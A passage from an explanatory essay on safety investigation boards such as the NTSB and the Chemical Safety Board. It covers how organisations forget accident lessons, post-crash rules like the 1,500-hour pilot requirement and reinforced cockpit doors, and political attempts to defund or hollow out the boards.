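This rough arithmetic is a good argument for a body that spreads lessons, because nearly all the benefit of an accident's lesson goes to firms that did not have the accident. The timing also favors outside bodies, because the effect at other mines grew stronger three or four years after an accident, when it was already fading at the mine that had the accident. Madsen thought tighter regulation was the likely reason for the later increase.

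But these mines had an outside regulator throughout the period. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration inspected them and investigated their accidents, yet the safety improvement that followed a fatal accident still disappeared within five years.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found a similar cycle among drug companies. Of the 146 firms they studied, 48 had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a medicine for safety reasons. After an error, a firm applied for fewer patents, tested its drugs more and published more articles related to new clinical trials. This caution faded over time. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) quotes Polidoro as explaining that firms cannot focus equally on safety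 and their other goals, so they swing between them.

Patents and articles measure a company's attention, not harm to patients. Kletz mostly blamed forgetting on people leaving, but the finding suggests that a drug company could keep all its staff and still drift back towards new products. An outside body whose only job is safety has no new products competing for its attention.

### What the boards' scores measure

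By September 2025, the NTSB had issued 15,682 recommendations and closed all but 1,143. The CSB had issued 1,061 by September 2026, with 129 still open, according to CSB's *Board Votes*. Both boards have closed roughly nine in ten, including some recommendations that the recipients refused to carry out.

The best overall figure for the NTSB's success rate dates from January 2007, when AIN reported that recipients had implemented 82% of the more than 12,100 recommendations the Board had issued since 1967. CSB's *Recommendations Statistics* from January 2017 show a similar rate for closed recommendations. Recipients had satisfied the CSB on 523 of the 599 it had closed by then, or 87%.

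Those scores are impressive for bodies that cannot make anyone obey, but they give a request to rewrite one company's manual the same weight as a request for a national rule. The boards do worse with regulators, the only recipients that can bind a whole industry. *Up in the Air*, an analysis by journalists at InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center, found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had either been marked "Closed—Unacceptable Action" or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (Trains.com, 2026) describes another journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

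A board can also raise its acceptance rate by asking for less. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, compared the CSB's work under two of its chairs in *Decline in Number and Scope of CSB Report Recommendations* (2018) and complained that the board had started to ask for fewer and narrower changes. The board may have had good reasons, but its acceptance rate would not show that it was asking for less.

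The rate also doesn't show whether a change lasts after the board closes the file. The CSB tries to find out, and its *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022) covers the 156 recommendations it closed between October 2014 and September 2019. Recipients had carried out 111 of these, or 71%, well below the longer-run figure. The board had closed the other 45 because the recipient refused or never answered, or because the request no longer applied or needed replacing.

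Of the 111 recommendations, 46 had produced a regulation, an industry guide or a technical standard. CSB staff looked these up and found all 46 still in effect. They could learn about changes inside companies only by asking. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs White House approval to ask ten or more members of the public the same questions, so the CSB wrote to nine organisations about 22 recommendations. Chevron, which had received four of them, declined to take part. The other eight said that 15 of their 18 recommendations were still in effect. One of the remaining three had lapsed because the plant had closed.

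This is weak evidence, since the companies were assessing their own work and only a few years had passed. People can also ignore a rule that remains in force. But the difference is in the direction we would expect from the slip-plate story. Every lesson that had become a published rule or standard was still in place, while some that depended on a single company were not.

The CSB does not claim to know whether its recommendations have reduced accidents. It wrote that it lacked a reliable count of chemical accidents to compare them with, because its list came from news reports. The count is slowly becoming more reliable. Since March 2020, companies have had to report serious releases to the board within eight hours, and it has received at least 586 reports, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*.

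Few studies link a board's recommendations to later accident rates. Most claims about how well boards work therefore rest on how often people accept their recommendations, which is easier to count than prevented accidents.

### Dust that everyone knew could explode

Fine dust from sugar, flour, plastic or metal can explode if enough of it hangs in the air and a spark ignites it. After three dust explosions killed 14 American workers in 2003, the CSB searched for earlier ones. In 2006 it published a study of 281 dust fires and explosions since 1980, which had killed 119 people. It asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, for a general rule on combustible dust. OSHA had issued a rule for grain handling in 1987, and grain explosions had since become less deadly.

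In February 2008, about 15 months after the study came out, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. The CSB found that the sugar industry had known of the danger since at least 1925. OSHA started work on a general dust rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

The record in this case is hard to fault. The CSB had collected reports of accidents that no single company could have seen together, published them, and asked the right regulator for the right kind of rule. The regulator did not act, and neither did a company whose industry had known about the hazard for 80 years.

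The CSB has also had trouble getting individual companies to respond to its recommendations. A metal dust explosion killed three workers at AL Solutions in West Virginia in 2010. CSB's *Records Details* show that in October 2020 the board closed four recommendations to the company under a label that covers both unacceptable action and no response.

A dust explosion at Didion Milling, a Wisconsin corn processor, killed five people in 2017. Didion had acted on none of the CSB's nine recommendations by August 2025, when the board criticised it publicly. Coyle (2025), in *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations*, reported that within about a month the board rated the company's response to all nine as acceptable. The recommendations stayed open, so the rating reflected Didion's promises as much as its actions.

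Embarrassment does not always make a company act. The paint and resin maker Yenkin-Majestic did not answer the CSB's letters about a fatal 2021 explosion in Ohio, even after pleading guilty to a federal crime over the accident, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026).

### Valves that nobody could reach

When a pipe breaks and the leak catches fire, the best way to limit the damage is to shut the valve that feeds the leak. Nobody can do that if the valve has only a hand wheel and the wheel is in the fire. Remote isolation means fitting valves that close automatically or that an operator can close from somewhere safe.

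Three American sites that had major fires in 2019 lacked adequate remote isolation. In March, storage tanks at Deer Park, Texas, burned for days. In June, a Philadelphia refinery leaked more than 300 tons of hydrocarbons and over two tons of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, and it never reopened after the fire and explosions. In November, explosions at the TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas, did about $153 million in damage to nearby homes and businesses, and fires burned inside the plant for more than a month. *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, takes these figures from the CSB's investigations.

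After a refinery fire in 2007, the CSB asked Valero to work out where its own company standard called for remotely operated valves and to install them. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that the board later reviewed this fire alongside another accident from 2005 and four from 2019. In its *Status Change Summary*, the board concluded that guidance on these valves had existed for many years but companies had not consistently followed it.

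CSB's *Remote Isolation of Process Equipment* (2024) therefore called for firmer requirements. It asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes standards for the oil industry, to specify when a plant needs remote isolation and to write "shall" instead of "should". It also asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and OSHA to make companies evaluate whether they need remote isolation valves. This last request is fairly modest, since a company could do the evaluation and decide it needs none.

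In March 2026 the board rated API's response acceptable but left the recommendation open, according to Messer's *Board Action Report* (2026). The recommendations to EPA and OSHA were still open on November 12, 2026, when the board released a video repeating the warning. Two years is not long for an American regulator to write a rule, but the board has had the same trouble with reactive chemicals, which can explode when they decompose or mix. Neither agency had made the changes the board wanted there, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board reissues call for stronger process safety management standards*.

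The video may reach plant managers who would never look up a 2007 refinery fire, but it can do little about a manager who already knows about the valves and has decided not to pay for them.

### When pressure makes firms learn less

Forcing companies to act is the obvious response to these cases, but it may have drawbacks. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) studied every recall between 1966 and 1999 by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States. Manufacturers began some recalls themselves and made others because the government required them. The researchers followed each company's later recalls to see whether it learned more from the voluntary recalls or the required ones.

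Voluntary recalls by carmakers led to a larger drop in later compulsory recalls than compulsory recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee attribute at least part of the difference to shallower learning after a compulsory recall. They were testing, among others, the theory that people under orders become defensive and do what the order requires, while people who chose to act are more committed to finding out what went wrong. The results went against a rival theory that firms need an outside shock before they will examine a problem properly. The effect differed between carmakers with a broad range of models and specialists.

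The measure is imperfect, however, because a company that habitually recalls cars before the government requires it to will have fewer compulsory recalls, even if its cars have just as many defects. Companies that volunteer may also be better run to begin with. And a compulsory recall still gets dangerous cars repaired, even if the manufacturer learns little from it.

Orders may therefore work well for fixing the defect they name but do little to make a company think about related ones. The DC-10 directives, which changed the doors and floors but left the backup controls alone, fit this pattern. A recommendation leaves the company more room to work out what a lesson means for its own equipment, if it takes the recommendation seriously. Madsen reached a related view about coal mines and wanted investigators to put more effort into establishing exactly what happened and less into punishing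 people.

### Inquiries that end with the report

British governments often respond to a disaster by setting up a public inquiry, usually led by a judge. The inquiry can compel witnesses and may take evidence for years, so its record can be as thorough as any board's. It then publishes a report and disbands, and its staff return to other jobs.

A House of Lords committee's September 2024 review, *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust*, found that governments too often failed to carry out recommendations, including ones they had accepted, and that nobody had the job of systematically checking whether they had done so. The committee warned that this made repeat disasters more likely and proposed a permanent committee of Parliament to follow up on inquiries' recommendations.

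Coroners, who investigate individual deaths in England, have a similar problem. A fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people in 2009. After the inquest in 2013, the coroner wrote to the government asking for clearer guidance on fire safety, including how to stop fire spreading over the outside of a building. The government had not published revised guidance by June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people.

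A British equivalent of the NTSB for buildings would have rated the government's reply and kept pressing for action. That might not have changed the outcome, given how long American regulators resisted the NTSB's recommendations on train control and cockpit cameras. But it would have made officials keep defending the delay in public, which hardly anyone was asking them to do after 2013.

A temporary inquiry's lessons can last if a permanent body takes over its recommendations and has the power to carry them out. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the government and industry accepted all of them. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, took charge of offshore safety and enforced the new rules after the inquiry had closed.

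### Which tasks outsiders do better

The evidence favours outside bodies most clearly on keeping lessons. In September 2026 the CSB voted on the status of a recommendation that followed a 2002 fire in Texas, which it had sent to the organisation that writes model building codes. The NTSB's chair is legally required to review its open recommendations at least every five years and decide whether to update, close or reissue them, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §1116*. At ICI, by contrast, Kletz could not find out even roughly when fitters had stopped using slip-plates.

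Outsiders are also better at recording serious accidents, because they can compare many companies and have less reason to protect any of them. This advantage doesn't extend to small events. A company sees thousands of leaks and slips that no board will ever investigate, but if Madsen's 7% is typical, it soon wastes the lessons from them. Reporting systems help in the industries that have them.

It is much less clear that outsiders are better at getting a lesson to the right person at the right time. The guidance on remote valves was public for years before the fires of 2019, much as the 1928 report was in ICI's files. An airworthiness directive solves this problem for a specific part by tying the lesson to the aircraft's maintenance record, but few other industries have anything like it.

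Companies are better placed to act. A determined plant manager can order a new valve this week, while a board has to persuade a company, a regulator or Congress. Six months after the NTSB finished its investigation of the Reagan National collision, its chair complained that "we are no closer today" to fixing many of the problems it had found (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). Regulators can make a reluctant company act, but in the dust and valve cases they did not use their powers.

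### Why aviation's record does not settle it

People who want a board for another industry usually point to airlines. From February 2009 until the collision in January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. The NTSB deserves part of the credit, but it is hard to say how much.

Engineers made jet engines far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. Airlines trained pilots in simulators, where mistakes hurt no one, and downloaded data from routine flights. Even a single improvement can come from several sources. TWA Flight 514's crash into a mountain in 1974 prompted the FAA to require large airliners to carry equipment that warns the crew when they are about to fly into the ground. The FAA could require it because engineers at a private company had already developed it.

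The NTSB also investigates crashes on American roads. It uses the same methods as in aviation and publishes the same kind of recommendation, but well over 35,000 people still die on the roads each year. Highway safety accounts for 454 of the Board's open recommendations, and aviation for 300.

The Board is in a much weaker position in highway safety than in aviation. It investigates every civil aviation accident but only selected highway crashes. A few manufacturers build nearly all airliners, professional pilots fly them, and one regulator can ground them. Road safety depends on 50 state governments and more than 200 million drivers. Most of those drivers will never hear of an NTSB recommendation, and no regulator can take them off the road for not following one.

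## Do rules written after accidents only guard against the last one?

Wide-body airliners got safer cabin floors after 346 people died near Paris, and American railways got automatic braking after 25 died in Los Angeles. Critics call this tombstone regulation, meaning safety rules adopted only after people have died. They often combine two separate complaints, that regulators wait for deaths before they act and that the resulting rules guard against the last accident but not the next one.

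Slow rulemaking and poorly fitting rules are separate problems, and reducing the delay may make the fit worse. An agency that publishes a rule a month after a crash has had little time to find out what the rule should say.

### The "tombstone agency"

Critics complained that safety rules came too late before they nicknamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the "tombstone agency". In 1979, Washington Monthly called the practice "blood-on-the-runway regulating" and gave the DC-10's cargo door as a classic example. Barry Popik's *Tombstone Agency*, a history of the phrase, quotes Mary Schiavo, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, in June 1996, a month after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. Schiavo said that people called the FAA the tombstone agency "because they wait for a major loss of life before making a safety change", so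 the name was apparently already in use. It is still used today, and JurisPro's *Tombstone Methodology and the Normalization of Deviance*, an essay on a website for expert witnesses, applies it to the Reagan National collision.

Lutte and Bowen, in *The FAA*, tested the nickname by comparing the FAA's activity in the year before and the year after six crashes of American airliners between 1988 and 1996, each of which killed at least 100 people. They counted new rules, inspections and penalties, and gave more weight to the measures that aviation experts thought did most for safety. Activity rose after all four crashes in the United States, by 5% in the smallest case and by 268% after the ValuJet crash. It fell by about a tenth after the two abroad, the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland and a crash in Colombia.

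Lutte and Bowen concluded that the FAA had earned its reputation. But six crashes is a small sample, and a burst of inspections afterwards doesn't prove that the agency had ignored a warning. It would be more worrying if inspectors had carried on as before. The FAA had also fined ValuJet $200,000 in the year before the crash, the only fine above $100,000 in the study, so someone at the agency had already noticed a problem. The contrast between crashes at home and abroad is more damaging, because it suggests that the agency was responding to public attention as well as to danger.

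Individual cases such as the fuel tanks and the DC-10 are better evidence of delay. The cost-benefit test causes some of this delay, because regulators can count few benefits from fixing a hazard that has not yet killed anyone.

### Why a new rule might miss

The complaint that rules written after accidents only guard against the last one is an argument in several steps, some stronger than others. The first step is about attention. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1999 that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and that each person's alarm feeds everyone else's. Politicians then spend money on the danger in the news, such as train collisions, even if a less newsworthy one, such as level crossings, kills more people.

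Hindsight makes the path that led to an accident look obvious, and people lose interest in other paths that could have ended just as badly. Galison makes a similar objection to naming a single probable cause.

Rules written after accidents pile up, since few politicians want to repeal one that bereaved families fought for. *Macroprudential Regulation, Complexity, and Systemic Risk* (Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira, 2026) describes the bank rules written after the 2008 crisis as stricter and more complex than the ones they replaced. But governments are now reconsidering those rules, and some lessons are lost. After two tanker spills in the 1990s, an official review led Britain to station four emergency towing vessels around its coast. Spending cuts in 2011 reduced these to one, according to Oil Spill Response's *Lessons Learned*.

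Finally, technology changes while the rules stay the same. Oil Spill Response argues that the switch from piston engines to jets did more for air safety than any other change in aircraft design, although airlines switched mainly for speed and economy. This point is weaker when a rule requires a result instead of a particular device. The FAA's limit on fuel tank flammability, for example, would still make sense for future tank designs.

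Accidents often repeat, and a rule written after the last one can then guard against the next. In December 1999 the single-hulled tanker *Erika* broke up and spilled its oil off France. The authorities began to phase out single-hulled tankers, but slowly, so that shipowners would not all need new ships at once. Less than three years later the *Prestige*, another single-hulled tanker, sank off Spain in almost identical circumstances. A rule aimed at the first accident would have suited the second, but it came too slowly. Regulators then sped up the phase-out, which led owners to move substandard ships to parts of the world with weaker rules.

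In *Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues found that governments respond to crises in very different ways. Some tighten standards, require more disclosure or reorganise their agencies, while others only disguise their inaction. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, the American government broke up the agency that had both collected money from offshore drilling and policed its safety. That conflict of interest could have contributed to many kinds of accident, so removing it guarded against more than a repeat of the same blowout. Whether the rule that follows a crisis is broad or narrow therefore depends on the case.

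### The 1,500-hour rule

On February 12, 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 lost too much speed on its approach to Buffalo, New York. A device shook the control column to warn the pilots of an approaching stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The captain pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward, and the plane stalled and hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

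Congress responded by requiring airline first officers to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, with some exceptions. They had previously needed about 250, while captains already needed 1,500. But the new rule would have let both Colgan pilots fly that night, since the captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, according to the NTSB's *Testimony of the Honorable Mark V. Rosenker*.

The number came from Congress. Rep. Tom Petri, Jerry Costello and two other leaders of the House transportation committee put it in a bill in July 2009, according to *Petri and Other Transportation Committee Leaders Introduce Bipartisan Air Safety Bill* (2009), from Petri's office. The House passed the bill 409 to 11 in October, as AIN's *House duty/fatigue bill passes by wide margin* (2009) reported, and Senator Chuck Schumer pushed for the requirement in the Senate.

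The NTSB adopted its report in February 2010, nearly four months after the House vote. It made 25 new recommendations, and The Air Current notes that none dealt with how many hours a pilot should have. The Board's chair, Deborah Hersman, described its concerns in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety* (2010). The captain had failed several flight tests, and Colgan had no formal programme for pilots who kept showing weaknesses. Airlines trained pilots to respond as a stall approached but did not make them practise recovering from a full stall.

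Supporters of the rule have a better argument than critics usually allow, because both pilots had less experience than it requires when Colgan hired them. The captain had 618 hours, according to Frontline's *FAA Proposes New Pilot Training Rules*. The first officer said in the cockpit that she had been hired with 1,600, but the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, reports that the FAA put the figure below 1,500. Subtracting her 774 hours in Colgan's type of aircraft from her total leaves 1,470, which fits the FAA's figure. The rule would therefore have delayed both careers. But the captain had flown more than 2,700 hours since he was hired and still pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. The foundation's president, Bill Voss, told the Senate in 2012 that a fixed number of hours "leaves too much to chance", since pilots may never meet the situation they need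 to learn about.

The FAA had to impose the flight-hour requirement but could not find a safety case for it. FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) estimated the cost at about $6.4 billion and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". The agency used what discretion it had to accept fewer hours from some pilots, such as 750 hours from those trained by the military and 1,000 from graduates with a bachelor's degree in aviation, which saved about $2.3 billion. It also added a training course and required first officers to qualify on the type of aircraft they would fly. It expected these additions to cost $313 million and bring $577 million in benefits.

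Other evidence points the same way. The transportation department's inspector general found no direct relationship between accidents and pilots' experience, although pilots with more time in the same type of aircraft had fewer accidents (*Letter to Senators Rockefeller, Hutchison and DeMint Regarding Commercial Aviation Accidents*, 2011). A 2018 study of nearly 10,000 new airline pilots, described by The Air Current, found that those with 1,500 hours or fewer tended to do better in their initial training than those with more. Doing well in training is not the same as flying safely for years, but a supporter of the rule would not expect this result.

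Defenders of the 1,500-hour rule mostly point to the safety record since it took effect. *Putting Public Safety Over Politics* (2023), an article republished by the pilots' union ALPA, says the skies had been safer since then than ever before. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the absence of similar crashes "no coincidence", according to AVweb's *1,500-Hour Rule Relaxation Oppposed*. But the same law also made the FAA rewrite its limits on pilots' working hours, create a database of their records and improve their training. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes, and the 1,500-hour requirement has the least evidence behind it.

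The rule may have helped indirectly, by making pilots scarce. The first officer on Flight 3407 had earned less than $16,000 in her first year at Colgan. She was ill that night, but calling in sick would have meant paying for a hotel room. Starting pay for first officers at regional airlines was about $21 an hour in 2009, and by 2022 two of these airlines were offering $90. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the rule's sponsors had hoped it would raise salaries. The Air Current suggests that pilots who are hard to replace may find it easier to refuse an unsafe flight. That is plausible, but no one has measured it. The rule is also an indirect way to raise pay, since young pilots must first find, and often pay for, more than a thousand extra hours in the air.

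Supporters have made the number hard to question. When safety specialist Bruce Landsberg was nominated to the NTSB, senators challenged him over his earlier criticism of the rule, according to AVweb's *NTSB Nominee Landsberg Faces Senate Hearing*.

The 1,500-hour rule would have done little to prevent even the accident that prompted it, though people often cite it as a rule that guards against the last accident. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) is a better example, because it requires airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls, which addresses the captain's actual mistake. It is also likely to help in future. The FAA found poor stall recovery among the recurring weaknesses when it reviewed a decade of accidents, and the NTSB had been asking for training in sudden losses of control since 1996.

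### The locked cockpit door

After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, regulators required airlines to strengthen their cockpit doors. Under international rules, these doors on large airliners must now withstand bullets, grenade fragments and attempts to break in, and either pilot must be able to lock them.

BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) explains how the cockpit door lock worked on an Airbus A320. The designers had allowed for pilots who collapsed, so a crew member outside could enter an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. But a conscious pilot could move a switch to "lock", which kept the door shut and disabled the keypad for five minutes. Without that switch, a hijacker could have forced the code out of a flight attendant.

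On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Within half a minute the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The cockpit recorder picked up the buzzer, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and finally violent blows. About ten minutes into the descent, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The co-pilot had been seriously mentally ill and had not told his employer.

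The BEA concluded that after 2001 nobody had fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit. There was already evidence of such a threat. Its investigators found 12 events since 1980 in which a crew member had crashed a plane deliberately, might have done so, or had endangered a flight because of a mental disorder. Seven of them happened before September 2001, including the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990. In November 2013, 16 months before the Germanwings crash, the captain of a Mozambican airliner waited until the co-pilot had gone to the toilet, then set the autopilot to descend to the ground, killing 33 people. As in the Germanwings crash, the cockpit recorder picked up knocking.

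This is a stronger case for the critics than the 1,500-hour rule, because a measure against one danger helped cause another. But the door can also protect passengers from a pilot. The BEA's summary is that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." In 2012 a JetBlue captain became delusional, left the cockpit and then tried to enter the code to get back in. Passengers held him down while the first officer and an off-duty captain landed the plane. A door that a captain could always open would have been dangerous that day.

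The BEA's investigators considered fingerprint readers, a key for a pilot leaving the cockpit, and moving the door so that the toilet was on the cockpit side. They did not recommend changing the doors because they thought each option would weaken security or add cost for little gain, and they saw a terrorist attack as the greater threat. Three days after the crash, Europe's aviation regulator had advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA saw some benefit in this, but noted that pilots had deliberately crashed planes with a colleague beside them, and that the second person could also be a risk.

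Its 11 recommendations dealt mainly with why a sick pilot would hide an illness, rather than with the door, so they addressed more than a repeat of the last accident. They covered medical checks, the income pilots lose when they cannot fly, support from colleagues, and when doctors should break confidentiality.

Strengthening the cockpit doors was probably still right, although nobody can count the hijackings they prevented. The regulators' mistake was to consider the doors only as a defence against hijackers. Searching old accident reports for pilots who had deliberately crashed would have taken little effort, and it might have led airlines to adopt the two-person rule, or better medical support, years earlier.

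### Using the moment after a crash

Accidents that look different often have the same underlying causes. Oil Spill Response lists poor training, cost-cutting and departures from standard procedure among the familiar ones, and all three appear in the Colgan case. A rule that addresses these causes can work even if the next crash does not resemble the last.

Regulators can also look for hazards before anyone dies. Near-miss reports help, as do safety management systems, which are a company's formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards in its everyday work. The 2010 law required the FAA to make airlines adopt these systems. Such tools make dangers easier to spot, but someone still has to act on them, as the Reagan National collision showed.

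The political will to pay for a change is often missing, and a disaster can briefly supply it. In 2005 the NTSB asked the FAA to require extra training for airline pilots who kept failing tests. The FAA instead sent airlines voluntary guidance, which its chief inspector for Colgan later testified he had never heard of. After the Colgan crash, Congress wrote remedial training into law. According to The Air Current, most of the law's other requirements also came from NTSB recommendations. A legislature that refused to act soon after a disaster would have lost all of these along with the 1,500-hour requirement.

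Congress did best when it took measures from the Board's existing list, as it had with train control after Chatsworth, and worst when it chose its own number of flight hours for first officers. It could have ordered the FAA to raise the standard by a fixed date and left the number of hours open until the investigators had reported. A regulator might use that freedom to do very little, so the law would also need a minimum requirement that applied if the agency missed the deadline.

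## What happens to the lessons when a board is defunded or dissolved?

After the Colgan crash, Congress could take measures from the NTSB's list because the NTSB still existed to maintain it. Other boards have been less secure. Since January 2025, the White House has twice asked Congress to close the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), and the Department of Homeland Security has dismissed every member of a young board that investigated cyberattacks. The White House has also removed two NTSB members.

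### Why boards are easy to cut

The CSB has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 employees. Closing it would save roughly two millionths of federal spending, but few voters would lose a job or a service they use.

Boards also annoy the people who might defend them, because they criticise both companies and the regulators that failed to stop those companies. In May 2026, while Congress was considering whether to close the CSB, its two remaining members wrote publicly that the administration's plan to loosen chemical accident rules was "a significant step backwards", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*.

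The chemical industry is fairly supportive of the CSB. In *White House proposes shutting down chemical safety agency*, Joselow quotes the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, as valuing the board's work and wanting it to continue. The Chlorine Institute was "deeply concerned" about the plan to close the board. Companies may well prefer an investigator that cannot fine them, and they can study their competitors' accidents at public expense.

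The harder problem is proving to a budget official that the board has prevented accidents. The damage to homes and businesses around Port Neches in 2019 equaled nearly 11 years of the CSB's budget, so the board would pay for itself by preventing one such accident a decade. It may have done so, but it has no way to show which accidents it prevented.

### Six attempts to close the Chemical Safety Board

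Congress created the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990, after growing frustration with how existing agencies investigated chemical disasters. The Clinton administration at first chose not to fund it and had the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigate major accidents together. Congress funded the board anyway, and it opened in 1998.

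President Trump has proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in all six of his budgets since 2017. In its own budget document for fiscal 2026, the CSB requested zero dollars and argued that it duplicated the work of EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told Joselow that this amounted to "We don't deserve to live; please kill us", and took it as a sign that the White House had imposed the wording.

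Congress again refused to defund the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The House had proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and in January 2026 both passed a spending package with $14 million for the board, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. By then the fiscal year was more than three months old. TribLive reported that the money let the CSB continue investigating a fatal explosion at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania.

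In April 2026 the White House again requested no funding for the CSB. The agency's *Budget Request FY 2027* explains the request as part of a plan to "streamline functions across government". That month a chemical leak at the Ames Goldsmith plant in Kanawha County, West Virginia, killed two workers and injured dozens of people. On May 26 a tank ruptured at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing eleven workers. The tank could hold 900,000 gallons of "white liquor", a caustic liquid used to make paper, and was about 90% full, according to *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026).

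CSB investigators reached Longview the next day with about four months of guaranteed funding. Their investigations generally take six to 18 months (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*). House Republicans had planned to cut the budget by more than 40%. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the Democrat who represents Longview, sits on the committee that writes the bill, and the House draft went back up to $14 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, 2026, *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish its version until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year the bill was meant to fund.

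It is uncomfortable that the board's best protection in 2026 may have been a disaster in the district of someone on the right committee.

### Does it duplicate EPA and OSHA?

EPA and OSHA also investigate chemical accidents, so the White House is right that their work overlaps with the CSB's. But they mainly check whether a company broke a rule, while the CSB investigates why the accident happened, a distinction Barab makes in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. After a toxic leak killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the CSB traced the leak to deferred maintenance, poor planning and poor communication between operators. An inspector who has to prove a violation has less reason to pursue causes that no rule covers.

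EPA and OSHA would also find it awkward to investigate gaps in their own regulations. The CSB's most important conclusion about dust explosions was that OSHA lacked a general rule on combustible dust. An OSHA team might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have been criticising its own employer. Congress ended that arrangement for transport accidents in 1974.

The CSB's 2026 budget document makes a better argument for eliminating the board. It says the board recommends policies it has "no authority to create or enforce", and that this work belongs in agencies that do have the authority. A regulator also has to consider what a rule would cost, which a board can avoid. But moving the work to OSHA would require moving investigators and money there too. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* quotes one critic who said the White House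 was "not looking at OSHA to replace this function".

Governments can also fold a board into a regulator openly, as ministers in England have proposed for the health service's investigator.

### Closing a board by leaving its seats empty

Congress can keep funding a board that has nobody to run it. The law provides for five CSB members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The board has not had all five since 2011, so presidents of both parties have left seats empty. One member left in July 2025, and only Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson remain.

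AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026) summarises a warning from the inspector general who audits the Chemical Safety Board. The board's two members, Owens and Johnson, can still act, but only if they agree. One member alone could approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations. If either left, the staff could finish the Longview investigation but would have no way to issue the report. Both terms expire in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*.

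The CSB came close to this in 2020, when it had one member, Katherine Lemos. She insisted that the regulations allowed her to act as a "quorum of one", according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with 'quorum of one,' adds staff*. The empty seats and staff vacancies did lasting damage. According to a statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-643*, the board had nine investigators, down from 24 at one time, and a backlog of unfinished investigations. Congress had rejected every request made in those years to close the board.

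The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the Department of Energy's defence nuclear sites. It has five seats but has had only one member since October 2025, too few for a quorum, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) by executive order in 2021, after Russian hackers used software from a company called SolarWinds to get into government networks. Its members were officials from agencies such as the FBI and experts from companies such as Google, and all kept their regular jobs.

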